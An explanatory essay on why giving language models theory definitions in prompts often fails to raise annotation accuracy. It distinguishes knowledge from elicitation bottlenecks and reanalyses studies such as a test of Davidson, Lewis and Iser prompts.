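# When theory in the prompt does not help a language model judge better, and how to tell whether knowledge or elicitation is the limit

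## Theory prompts, judgement tasks and the ways a prompt can fail

A theory prompt gives a language model concepts, definitions or principles from a theory before the model makes a judgement. Researchers use theory prompts to try to improve how models label political speeches, grade essays, assess moral dilemmas or forecast events, but accuracy often stays flat or falls. A popular explanation, which is sometimes correct, is that the model had already learned the theory from its training text, so the prompt added nothing new. Several other causes produce the same results.

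The first case is narrative perspective, which literary theorists who follow Gérard Genette call focalization. They distinguish three modes. In internal focalization, the narration is limited to what one character perceives and thinks ("Mara heard the gate and knew that her brother was late again"). In external focalization, it is limited to what an onlooker could observe ("A woman stood at the window. A man came up the path"). In zero focalization, an omniscient narrator moves between minds ("Mara was angry, her brother was ashamed, and neither of them knew about the letter").

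To label thousands of paragraphs, a researcher can send each one to a model with a plain prompt, which states the task and the permitted answers but not the theory, such as "Is this paragraph internal, external or zero?" A theory prompt defines each mode before asking the question. With either prompt, the labelling is a judgement task, meaning one whose answer is an assessment or interpretation. The researcher scores the answers to such tasks against human labels or, for forecasts, against later events.

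In *Says Who?* (2024), Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues compared two such prompts on paragraphs from Stephen King's novels. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 84.8% with the definitions and 84.5% without them, which they wrote "may indicate" that the model understood focalization from its training. The inference at issue is that if theory in the prompt does not help, the model already knew it.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability or knowledge that it already has. A model that fails because it lacks information the task needs has a knowledge bottleneck, and someone has to supply that information. If the model has the information but the prompt does not get the model to use it, there is an elicitation bottleneck, which a different prompt, worked examples or further training might fix. When adding theory to the prompt does not help, a researcher who confuses the two bottlenecks may choose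 the wrong remedy, or give up while the model could still improve.

### How researchers score a judgement

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the human label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose human readers call 70 of 100 paragraphs internal, 20 external and 10 zero. A program that answers "internal" every time is 70% accurate, even though it does nothing to distinguish the three types.

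Researchers therefore often report F1, which they compute label by label. Say a model answers "zero" eight times and is right six times. Its precision, the share of its "zero" answers that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true zero paragraphs that it finds, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

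Macro F1 averages the F1 of all labels equally, while weighted F1 weights each label by its frequency. If adding definitions to the prompt raised F1 on zero focalization by 0.20 and changed nothing else, macro F1 would rise by about 0.07 but weighted F1 by only 0.02, so a real improvement on a rare label can look like no improvement in weighted F1.

All of this treats the human labels as the truth, but human labellers disagree. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two labellers who each call 70% of paragraphs internal and 30% external would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.52. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and allows more than two labellers. The readers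 of the King paragraphs reached an alpha of 0.55 in one round and 0.65 in the next.

Disagreement among readers limits the score. If seven in ten competent readers would call a paragraph internal and three in ten external, no answer can match a randomly chosen reader more than 70% of the time. Over a whole dataset, the best possible accuracy against a random reader is the average share of readers who choose each text's most popular label. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied this reasoning to GoEmotions, a collection of texts with emotion labels, and concluded that at least about 33% of a typical classifier's error was irreducible. That figure is only a lower bound. With only three or four labellers per text, nobody can estimate those shares well, and Inoshita's estimates of the irreducible part ranged from 38% to an impossible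 103% depending on the statistical method.

A model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other, so the agreement between two labellers is not a ceiling on its score, though many researchers treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They trained a simple model on labels from two noisy simulated labellers. The model reached an F1 of 0.67 against those labellers, who reached only 0.58 against each other. The paragraph with the seven-to-three split shows why. A model that always answers "internal" matches a random reader 70% of the time, but two random readers match each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because each sometimes gives the minority answer. Agreement between labellers still predicts a model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across the simulations.

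A better way to estimate the ceiling is to compare single labellers with the pooled answer of the whole group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this with 1,000 random draws of single labellers per dataset, and even then a model can exceed the estimate. Pooled labels are steadier than any one person's, so they are easier to match. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of quality ratings for scientific figures, an AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two individual humans came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the system is superhuman. Once a model gives the majority answer on nearly every text, further gains come mostly from matching the quirks of one panel of labellers, which leaves little for a theory prompt to improve.

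### What a model has learned before it reads the prompt

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. For a well-known theory, this includes textbooks, student essays and reviews that use its terms. Post-training then adjusts the model using example instructions and answers, human ratings of its replies, and rewards for solving problems. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) argue that these stages leave a model with its own concept of, for example, "toxic" speech, which may differ from a researcher's definition.

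Reasoning models are trained, after pretraining, to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, notes that by May 2026 users of the leading models could turn this reasoning on or off, and that published evaluations lag behind the models available when they appear. So a finding that theory in the prompt doesn't help is about one model in one configuration. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way by default, is far behind the best models of late 2026.

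### Six explanations of a flat result

A popular explanation for why theory in the prompt doesn't help is that the model already uses the concept. Suppose a researcher asks which of 200 speeches are populist, and the prompt defines populism as setting a pure people against a corrupt elite. If the model already looks for that when it reads the word "populist", the definition changes nothing. Casanova and colleagues found something similar when they asked nine models to explain toxicity in their own words and compared the explanations with the official definitions behind six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition also labelled that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset). On the five main datasets, the official definitions raised mean accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. But definitions, examples and automatic prompt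 refinement corrected just 34.8% of the errors the models made without them, so what the models knew was not enough to get the remaining cases right.

A prompt can also fail because the model lacks knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. Suppose a researcher asks whether remarks in a village council's minutes are insults, and the prompt sets out a theory of politeness. One councillor calls another "the miller", which in that village has meant a cheat since a scandal decades ago. No theory of politeness contains that fact. Such gaps can be large for recent slang. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested models on new Korean words. Commercial models could define 34.7% of the words that predated the end of their training data, and 11.1% of the later ones. On a separate question about how a word was formed, supplying the correct definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for the later words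 and 3.3 points for the earlier ones.

Adding the right missing text to a prompt can help a great deal. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), glossary entries raised accuracy on questions about Reddit communities' own terms from 0.657 to 0.932. But definitions changed the score for extracting clauses from contracts by at most 0.3 points. That task depends on what a clause says, which is mostly clear from the clause itself.

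A model can also define a concept correctly but misapply it, which is an application failure. It might define dramatic irony as a situation in which the audience knows something a character does not, and then attach the label to every scene with a sarcastic remark. Such a model could have written the theory prompt itself, so reading one is unlikely to help. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to decide whether an example was an instance of a concept they had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.55.

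That number is on a scale where pure guessing scores 1. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, converts it to an ordinary error rate of about 28% on yes-or-no questions and criticises the study for having no human baseline. The criticism is fair, because people also memorise definitions they cannot use, and some of the examples may have been hard. Still, 28% is far above the models' error rate on the definitions, though the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

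Sometimes a prompt fails because its theory does not match the labels. For example, a prompt might tell a model to grade essays for the originality of their argument, when the teachers who supplied the grades mostly rewarded clean grammar. A model that follows this prompt will correct some grades and make others wrong. If it corrects 15 and makes 15 wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the prompt changed 30 answers.

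Real definitions differ in this way. One widely used definition of a protest excludes labour strikes, which another includes. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of protest, terrorism, hate speech and three other concepts. Changing the definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, and always changed more labels than rewording it did. Casanova and colleagues found that a hate speech definition borrowed from one dataset gave slightly higher accuracy across their toxicity tasks (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions (82.0%). They suggest that some datasets' labels may fit another definition better than the stated one.

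Theory in the prompt may not help because scores are already at the ceiling. Suppose a model sorts 200 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 188 right with or without theory in the prompt, and the 12 it misses are mixed reviews on which the labellers split almost evenly. A better theory of sentiment could not reliably raise that score, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it would help on harder texts.

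Finally, the experiment may be too small. For example, the plain prompt might get 80 of 100 paragraphs right and the theory prompt 84, with nine answers corrected and five broken. The 95% confidence interval for the gain then runs from about −3 to +11 percentage points. The true effect could be a large benefit or a small harm, so a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence about whether the theory helps.

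Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study needs about 393 items per group for 80% power to detect a small effect, roughly a rise from 80% to 87%. That figure assumes separate items for each group; a study that runs both prompts on the same texts usually needs fewer. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of stored memories in language models, observed a difference of 0.009 on 172 items but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It would have needed 10 to 15 times as many items to detect a difference that small. Large, familiar tests can also lack power. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight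 gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### Why a flat result does not show that the model already knew

If the model already uses the concept, a flat result is likely. But it is also likely under the five other explanations, and that is what spoils the inference. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write K for "the model already uses the concept" and F for a flat result:

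$$\frac{P(K \mid F)}{P(\text{not } K \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid K)}{P(F \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)}$$

Suppose that a flat result has a probability of 90% if K is true and 70% if it is not, and that a researcher initially gives K a probability of 50%. The flat result raises that probability only to 56%. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, the result supports K only to the extent that the researcher has made the other explanations improbable. Those explanations can also occur together, in one experiment and even on one text.

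A high score with the plain prompt rules out guessing, but it doesn't show what the model relied on. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with human labellers shows that a model is a reliable labeller, not that it tests for what the theory describes. The model may rely on a surface feature that tends to accompany the concept. Pita's example is a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged romantic attraction. They agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with whether the daters later exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in those conversations it weakly predicted that the daters would exchange details.

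Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, show that a score that barely changes when definitions are added can reveal little about whether the model uses them. On news reports of US protests, the small open model Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.665 with the label names alone and 0.658 with the full written definitions. They then swapped the definitions among the labels, so that "rally", for instance, might carry the definition of a different kind of event. The model followed the swapped definitions on 10.75% of the texts and the original meaning of the labels on 55.80%. So it relied largely on the label names and mostly ignored definitions that conflicted with them.

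Definitions had a much larger effect in Mamaev and colleagues' study, but that study used larger and newer models, and each definition was a plausible account of the word it defined. Mistral-7B plainly had some notion of a rally before it was given the prompt. The two F1 scores cannot show whether that notion was the researchers' concept or only picked out many of the same news reports.

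## What a fixed text in a prompt can and cannot add

Suppose a researcher pastes the same page on focalization above each of 1,000 paragraphs. The page cannot help a model tell paragraph 17 from paragraph 18, because it is identical for both. Information theory makes this exact. Write X for the paragraph, Y for its label, C for the added page and H for entropy, which is average uncertainty in bits. For a reader who has the paragraph and already knows the labelling rule, the Shannon information that the page carries about the label is

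$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) = 0$$

C never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about any one label.

Text that changes from item to item does not have this limit. For each report of political violence in Pakistan, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 20 most similar reports that human coders had already labelled, and put them in the prompt. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.548 with the codebook (the coders' written definitions) alone to 0.774. Much of this improvement came from the retrieved labels themselves. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement.

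A fixed theory summary contains no such clues about individual texts. It can still raise accuracy by showing the model which rule the researcher means, or by making that rule easier to compute.

### Which rule does the researcher mean?

A rule here is any way of assigning labels to texts. For focalization, the intended rule is Genette's. A tempting rival is grammatical person, on which a paragraph is internal if a character narrates it as "I". The label "internal" fits both. If r is a rule, x the text, and c the rest of the prompt, the model's probability for a label y is

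$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_r p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid x, c)$$

Each rule gives the label some probability, and the model's output is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how probable each rule is given the prompt. The formula assumes that c affects the output only through the choice of rule, so once the rule is settled, adding more theory does not change the output.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In the theory, a hidden "concept" generates each training document, so a model that predicts the next word well must infer the concept from the words so far. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German",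 "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" is an odd document, but the concept linking names to nationalities explains it better than most other concepts do. As examples are added, the combined probability of the wrong concepts shrinks towards zero relative to the right one, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural format takes away.

Xie and colleagues proved this for documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical processes for producing sequences. They also trained small networks on artificial data of this kind and found that in-context learning depended on the data having hidden concepts. Real training text is far messier, and their prompts contained examples rather than definitions, but a definition is also evidence about the task. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies a similar sum over tasks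 to prompts in general, with features such as particular words as the evidence. Researchers often include definitions for this reason. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) justifies the definitions in its prompts as aligning the model with the research concept "rather than colloquial usage".

The size of the benefit depends on what the model would have done anyway. Suppose that following Genette's rule gives the right label for 85% of paragraphs, with the rest lost to hard passages and noisy labels, and that following grammatical person gives the right label for 55%. If the model puts weight w on Genette's rule and draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities, its expected accuracy is

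$$0.85w + 0.55(1 - w) = 0.55 + 0.30w$$

If the weight w is already 0.90 with the plain prompt, accuracy is 82.0%, and a definition that raises w to 0.98 brings accuracy to 84.4%. That is a gain of about five paragraphs in 200, which a small experiment would probably miss. If w starts at 0.20, raising it to 0.98 increases accuracy from 61.0% to 84.4%.

The second case also needs a much clearer definition. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds. Raising the weight from 0.90 to 0.98 means raising the odds from 9:1 to 49:1, a factor of about 5.4, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.98 requires a factor of 196. A definition that multiplies the odds by only 5.4 would raise the weight from 0.20 to about 0.58, and accuracy to about 72%. So a vague definition may be enough when the label name is nearly sufficient by itself, but too weak when the name is misleading.

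Researchers often have the model give its most probable label instead of a random draw. Then the weight matters only when it crosses a threshold. If both rules assign their labels with equal confidence, the rule with more weight decides every paragraph on which they differ:

| Weight on the intended rule | Accuracy if the model draws answers at random by probability | Accuracy if it gives the most probable label |
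|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 61.0% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% | 85% |
| 0.98 | 84.4% | 85% |

In the last column, a definition that raises the weight from 0.90 to 0.98 changes no answers. In practice the weights differ from paragraph to paragraph, so a few answers would probably change.

Choosing the right rule cannot raise accuracy above 85%, regardless of how the model answers, because it does not make the model better at applying that rule. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) measures how much a prompt reveals about the task by the mutual information between the two. With two possible rules, a prompt can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about which rule the researcher means. Once a sentence has removed that uncertainty, ten more pages of theory cannot reduce it further.

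### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

The formula works most easily when the model learned the intended rule in pretraining. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition, where the model identifies a familiar task from the prompt and applies what pretraining taught it about that task. They distinguish it from the harder case of task learning, where the model picks up a new mapping from texts to labels.

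They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. To isolate recognition, they labelled the examples in the prompt at random. A positive film review might be labelled "negative", but the reviews and the label words still showed that the task was to classify sentiment. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the model could learn the rule only from how texts were paired with labels.

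Even the smallest models could recognise tasks. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points when given eight randomly labelled examples. Recognition barely improved with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. Task learning improved more slowly on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

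A theory prompt that defines a familiar concept helps only with task recognition, which the label words alone may already make possible. A definition that gives "positive" a meaning specific to the prompt requires task learning. Pan and colleagues tested models that are now old, and gave them examples instead of definitions, so their distinction is more useful today than their numbers. The distinction may also be less sharp than it looks. Pan and colleagues concede that apparent learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the arbitrary labels back to concepts it already has.

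*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the two abilities during pretraining and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a model can't learn a truly new rule from a prompt, because the evidence multiplies the rule's prior probability, which is zero. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model learned the concept in the prompt during pretraining. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that a model can carry out a new task by combining familiar steps. Suppose a codebook defines a "marked" paragraph as one that names a place and contains a question. That rule probably appears in no training document, but a model can apply it by looking for a place name and then for a question.

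### Making the rule easier to compute

Even a reader who knows the rule may be unable to apply it. Whether 918,082 is divisible by 11 follows from the number alone, so a reminder of the test for divisibility adds no Shannon information. But someone who can't do the division in their head can use the test. They alternately subtract and add the digits (9 − 1 + 8 − 0 + 8 − 2 = 22), and because 22 is divisible by 11, so is 918,082. A theory prompt might help a model in the same way, by replacing "Is this speech populist?" with the easier questions of whether the speaker describes a pure people and whether they set that people against a corrupt elite.

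Shannon's theory does not account for this benefit because it assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted enemy messages that are encrypted. They are useless to a reader who cannot break the code, but in Shannon's sense they contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

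Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The conditional predictive $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest average penalty that these methods can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the correct label y when its input is the text x. The penalty is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 1/2, and 2 bits if it is 1/4. The predictive $\mathcal{V}$-entropy $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is defined in the same way as $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$, but without the text as input. The usable information in the text is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, these become Shannon's quantities.

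For a theory prompt, the relevant quantity is how much the added text c gives a reader who already has x. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this kind of conditional measure to find what a feature adds beyond a baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, c)$$

When c is the same for every item, the gain can be positive only if the family lacks a method that does equally well from x alone. Suppose a method f does well by reading both x and c. Because c never changes, some function f′ gives the same answers from x alone, with c built in: f′[x] = f[x, c]. If the family contains f′, the text adds nothing. A model that the researcher can fine-tune on plenty of labelled texts comes close to this case, since training can build the theory into its weights. A model with frozen weights may have no such f′ available, and then the prompt is the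 only way to supply c.

Xu and colleagues' measure can never be negative, because they require that the reader can always ignore extra input. A frozen language model offers no such guarantee. The theory passes through the same network as the text, and it can change the answer even when it is irrelevant. For a single frozen model g, the effect of the theory on one text is

$$\log_2 \frac{g(y \mid x, c)}{g(y \mid x)}$$

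where y is again the correct label. If the theory raises the probability of the correct label from 0.60 to 0.75, the gain is 0.32 bits. Accuracy stays the same, because the correct label was already the most probable one. If the theory lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.30, the loss is one bit, and on a yes-or-no question the answer becomes wrong.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a score of this kind for individual texts. They fine-tuned one model on texts with their labels and another on the labels with the texts blanked out, then compared the probabilities the two gave to each text's label. A negative score means the model would have done better by ignoring the text, which often indicates that the text is mislabelled. They also found that when they trained models for too long, usable information fell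 to its lowest point while accuracy had dropped only slightly, because the models became less certain of correct labels long before they began to get them wrong.

*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) replaces the fine-tuning with two prompts, one with the texts and one without. A researcher could compare a theory prompt with a plain prompt in much the same way, and might find an effect that accuracy does not show. The comparison requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose.

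Chain of thought is added computation. It differs from text to text, unlike a theory summary, but the model writes it from the text and the prompt, so it adds no Shannon information about the label. Like decryption, it can make information that is already there usable. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) measures both how much more probable a prompt makes the right output and how much thinking it saves the model, and a model without a hint can compensate by thinking longer. If that is right, a checklist drawn from a familiar theory should help a model that answers at once more than a reasoning model, which can write the checklist itself. But thinking cannot supply a missing fact, such as what "the miller" meant in one village.

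### Where definitions bring gains

The mixture formula predicts small gains when the name of a concept already points to the intended rule, and large gains when it points elsewhere. Toxicity is a familiar concept, and Casanova and colleagues found only a small average gain from official definitions. The three models that were least accurate without a definition gained the most (3.4, 3.0 and 2.3 points), while the most accurate, Qwen-2.5-72B, lost 1.1. We would expect this if the better models already put most of their weight on the right rule, but chance would also produce some of this pattern, since a model with an unluckily low first score tends to improve on the second.

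Mishra and colleagues' tests allow a comparison within one study. The table gives F1 with the label names alone and with the codebook:

| Task and model | Label names | Codebook |
|---|---|---|
| US protests, Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| US protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.664 | 0.652 |
| Violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B | 0.449 | 0.548 |
| Violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.591 | 0.704 |

"Rally" and "march" are nearly self-explanatory. The Pakistan codebook sorts violence partly by who attacked whom and how, which readers can't tell from a name like "terrorism". This fits the formula well, although the codebooks can also include clarifications and examples, which may account for some of the gain. On a third task, sorting sentences from party platforms into 49 policy categories, the gain was only 0.010 with Mistral and 0.042 with Llama. That comparison is less controlled, because the codebook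 prompt usually showed only the 30 most relevant categories.

The largest gains come from supplying definitions for words that a document redefines. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, definitions raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97% on questions about the vocabulary of two fictional businesses. Without the definitions, its error rate was 44% on questions about redefined common words and 25% on those about invented words. The formula explains the difference, because only the common words bring a strong rival rule with them.

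Definitions can change a model's labels even when the concept is familiar. Casanova and colleagues tested some definitions borrowed from other datasets. The narrow ones, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar identity, led the models to flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The correct definitions changed 11.3% of the labels. Each text had only two possible labels, so every change either corrected an error or created one. The net gain was about two points, so the definitions must have corrected six or seven labels in every hundred and introduced about five errors.

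### What the formula leaves out

Researchers disagree about whether language models weigh rules by Bayes' theorem. Falck and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *AutoElicit* (2024), found that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly requires that a Bayesian learner's predictions not drift on average as it takes in data it has itself predicted. But *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can retrieve a memorised task in an approximately Bayesian way, and that this is one of two ways they infer tasks. The worked example above needs only that the model's answers behave like a weighted mixture of rules, which is a weaker condition than exact Bayesian inference.

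The formula also leaves out distraction. It treats text that carries no evidence about the rule as harmless, but in a real prompt such text may make the model perform worse. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed the edits that automatic tools make to prompts. Edits that added complexity or general instructions about how to proceed were associated with smaller gains on mathematical and multi-step problems. The analysis is observational and does not cover judgement tasks, so it gives only a reason to suspect that long theory prompts hurt performance. On Xie and colleagues' artificial data, a prompt with no examples sometimes beat one with a few, probably because of the unnatural format.

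The formula also assumes that the model reads the instructions correctly. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in the Pakistan codebook, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions on 12.9% of reports and the original ones on 20.9%. On the other 65.3%, its label matched neither. Some of these were ordinary errors, since the model made many even with the correct codebook. But a mixture of the old and new rules does not readily explain so many labels that fit neither, so the conflict itself probably disrupted the labelling. The strongest recent models follow definitions much better. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* found that OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 test questions that redefined a word, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

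A model can follow the text perfectly and still misjudge cases if the text does not fully state the rule. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses a codebook for identifying "credit claiming", in which politicians take credit for benefits to their voters. Some of the category's boundaries may have depended on the original coders' training and discussions, which the published codebook does not fully record. A model or a new human coder with only the codebook would have to guess at those boundaries.

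## Experiments in which theory in the prompt did not raise accuracy

Writing the test items from the theory itself avoids the gaps in a published codebook. Pichler and Pagel (2026) did this for three theories in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*. Adding the theory to the prompt lowered the average score for each theory.

### Test items written from a theory

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a theory of truth for a language can serve as a theory of what its sentences mean. Pichler and Pagel turned this into a rule that a statement about a newspaper article is true if the article implies it and false if the article implies the opposite. For example, if an article gives a man's age as 42, the statement that he is 52 is false. Pichler and Pagel left out statements that the article does not settle.

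For fiction, Pichler and Pagel used the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what is true in a story beyond what its author wrote. They separately tested three principles for deciding this. Under the strictest, a statement is true only if it follows from what the story tells. The reality principle adds the facts of our own world, and the mutual belief principle instead adds what people believed when the story came out. For a story by the Austrian writer Arthur Schnitzler, one test statement is that the emperor of Austria-Hungary is named Franz Joseph. This is false under the strictest principle because the story never mentions an emperor. It is also false under the reality principle, for which they used present-day knowledge, because there is no such emperor today. It is true under the mutual belief principle because Schnitzler's first readers believed it.

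The literary theorist Wolfgang Iser wrote about gaps, the connections that a text leaves unstated and its reader has to supply. In this experiment, the model labeled each statement as true, false or a gap ("not fully articulated"). In Schnitzler's story, "Anna has curly hair" is true and "Anna has straight hair" is false. "Anna left the narrator" is a gap, because the story leaves out how the affair ended.

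All the items were in German. There were 170 for Davidson, 68 to 74 for each of Lewis's principles in each of two stories, and 60 per story for Iser. Pichler and Pagel kept only the items whose label they agreed on, so noisy labels are less of a worry than in most studies of this kind.

They compared three prompts. The basic prompt gave the model the text and had it complete a sentence about whether the statement was true. The plain prompt gave the model the role of a literary scholar and asked it to choose from a list of labels. The theory prompt added the principle, and for Lewis also told the model to read "and", "or" and "if … then" in their strict logical sense. Google's Gemini Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3 Next and Mistral's Ministral 14B each answered every prompt two or three times.

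Across the four models, the plain prompt beat the theory prompt by an average of about 0.16 F1 on Lewis's principles, 0.25 and 0.20 on the two Iser stories, and 0.06 on Davidson. The basic prompt failed, averaging 0.373 on Davidson, which is what a program would score by giving every statement the more common label. Pichler and Pagel attribute this failure to the models' training as assistants, after which the models no longer simply continue a text.

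### Where the losses came from

The theory affected the four models differently. On Iser's gaps, it raised Gemini's macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.75 on the Schnitzler story and from 0.64 to 0.78 on the other story, by Wolfgang Borchert. Claude's score fell from 0.41 to at most 0.02 on Schnitzler and from 0.37 to 0.00 on Borchert, where Ministral also scored 0.00.

Those zeros are suspicious, because giving every item the same valid label would score about 0.18. A macro F1 of 0.00 means that the model got practically none of the 60 items right, and a model choosing among the three labels at random would do that badly less than once in ten billion attempts. Even a model that misunderstood Iser should have been able to say that Anna has curly hair. More likely, the two models answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, perhaps with an explanation attached or a differently worded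 label. Pichler and Pagel report no count of invalid answers, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the zeros reflect a formatting failure and don't show whether the theory helped.

Claude also pulls down the overall average. Across all nine tasks, the plain prompt's lead was 0.20 for Claude, 0.09 for Ministral, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.01 for Gemini. Leaving Claude out reduces the average lead from 0.09 to 0.06. (The results by task imply an average lead of about 0.16, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

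One model's low score also makes the Davidson result look contradictory. The best single score, 0.953, came from Gemini with the theory prompt, and according to the paper's abstract, Davidson is the task on which theory helped. But the average across the four models was 0.778 with the theory and 0.833 without it. With the theory, Gemini, Qwen and Ministral scored 0.945, 0.840 and 0.822, while Claude scored 0.507. Neither the best score nor the average is a good guide, because the best score reflects the strongest model on a good run, and Claude's score, which may reflect a formatting failure, pulls down the average. Comparing each model's scores with and without the theory is more useful, and Gemini scored slightly higher with it.

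Pichler and Pagel suspected that logical symbols in the Davidson prompt had confused the models, so they replaced the symbols with words. The average score fell further, to 0.730, and Claude's fell to 0.386. They suggest that the notation gives models a structure to follow. The result makes the symbols an unlikely cause of the losses on the Davidson prompt, the only one they tested this way.

They also tested, for each model and task, whether the prompts produced significantly different answers. They report that theory and plain prompts did so in only 17% of cases, but their results table implies 8%. It lists 75 significant differences in 108 comparisons. They report that every comparison with the basic prompt was significant, and those account for 72 of the 75, which leaves 3 of the 36 comparisons between theory and plain prompts. With about 70 items, a model could lose ten correct answers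 and gain three, a fall of ten points, without the difference being significant. Even so, it is hard to see how Claude's collapse on Schnitzler could not have been significant, which is another reason to treat these figures with caution.

The Lewis result is the most surprising because the theory prompt contained information that the model needed. The plain prompt was identical for all three principles, so a model that answered it consistently had to get the emperor wrong under at least one of them. The theory prompt specified which principle applied. This seems to have worked for the strictest principle and Schnitzler's story, where Gemini scored 1.000 with the theory prompt and 0.879 with the plain one. Elsewhere the plain prompt had the higher average.

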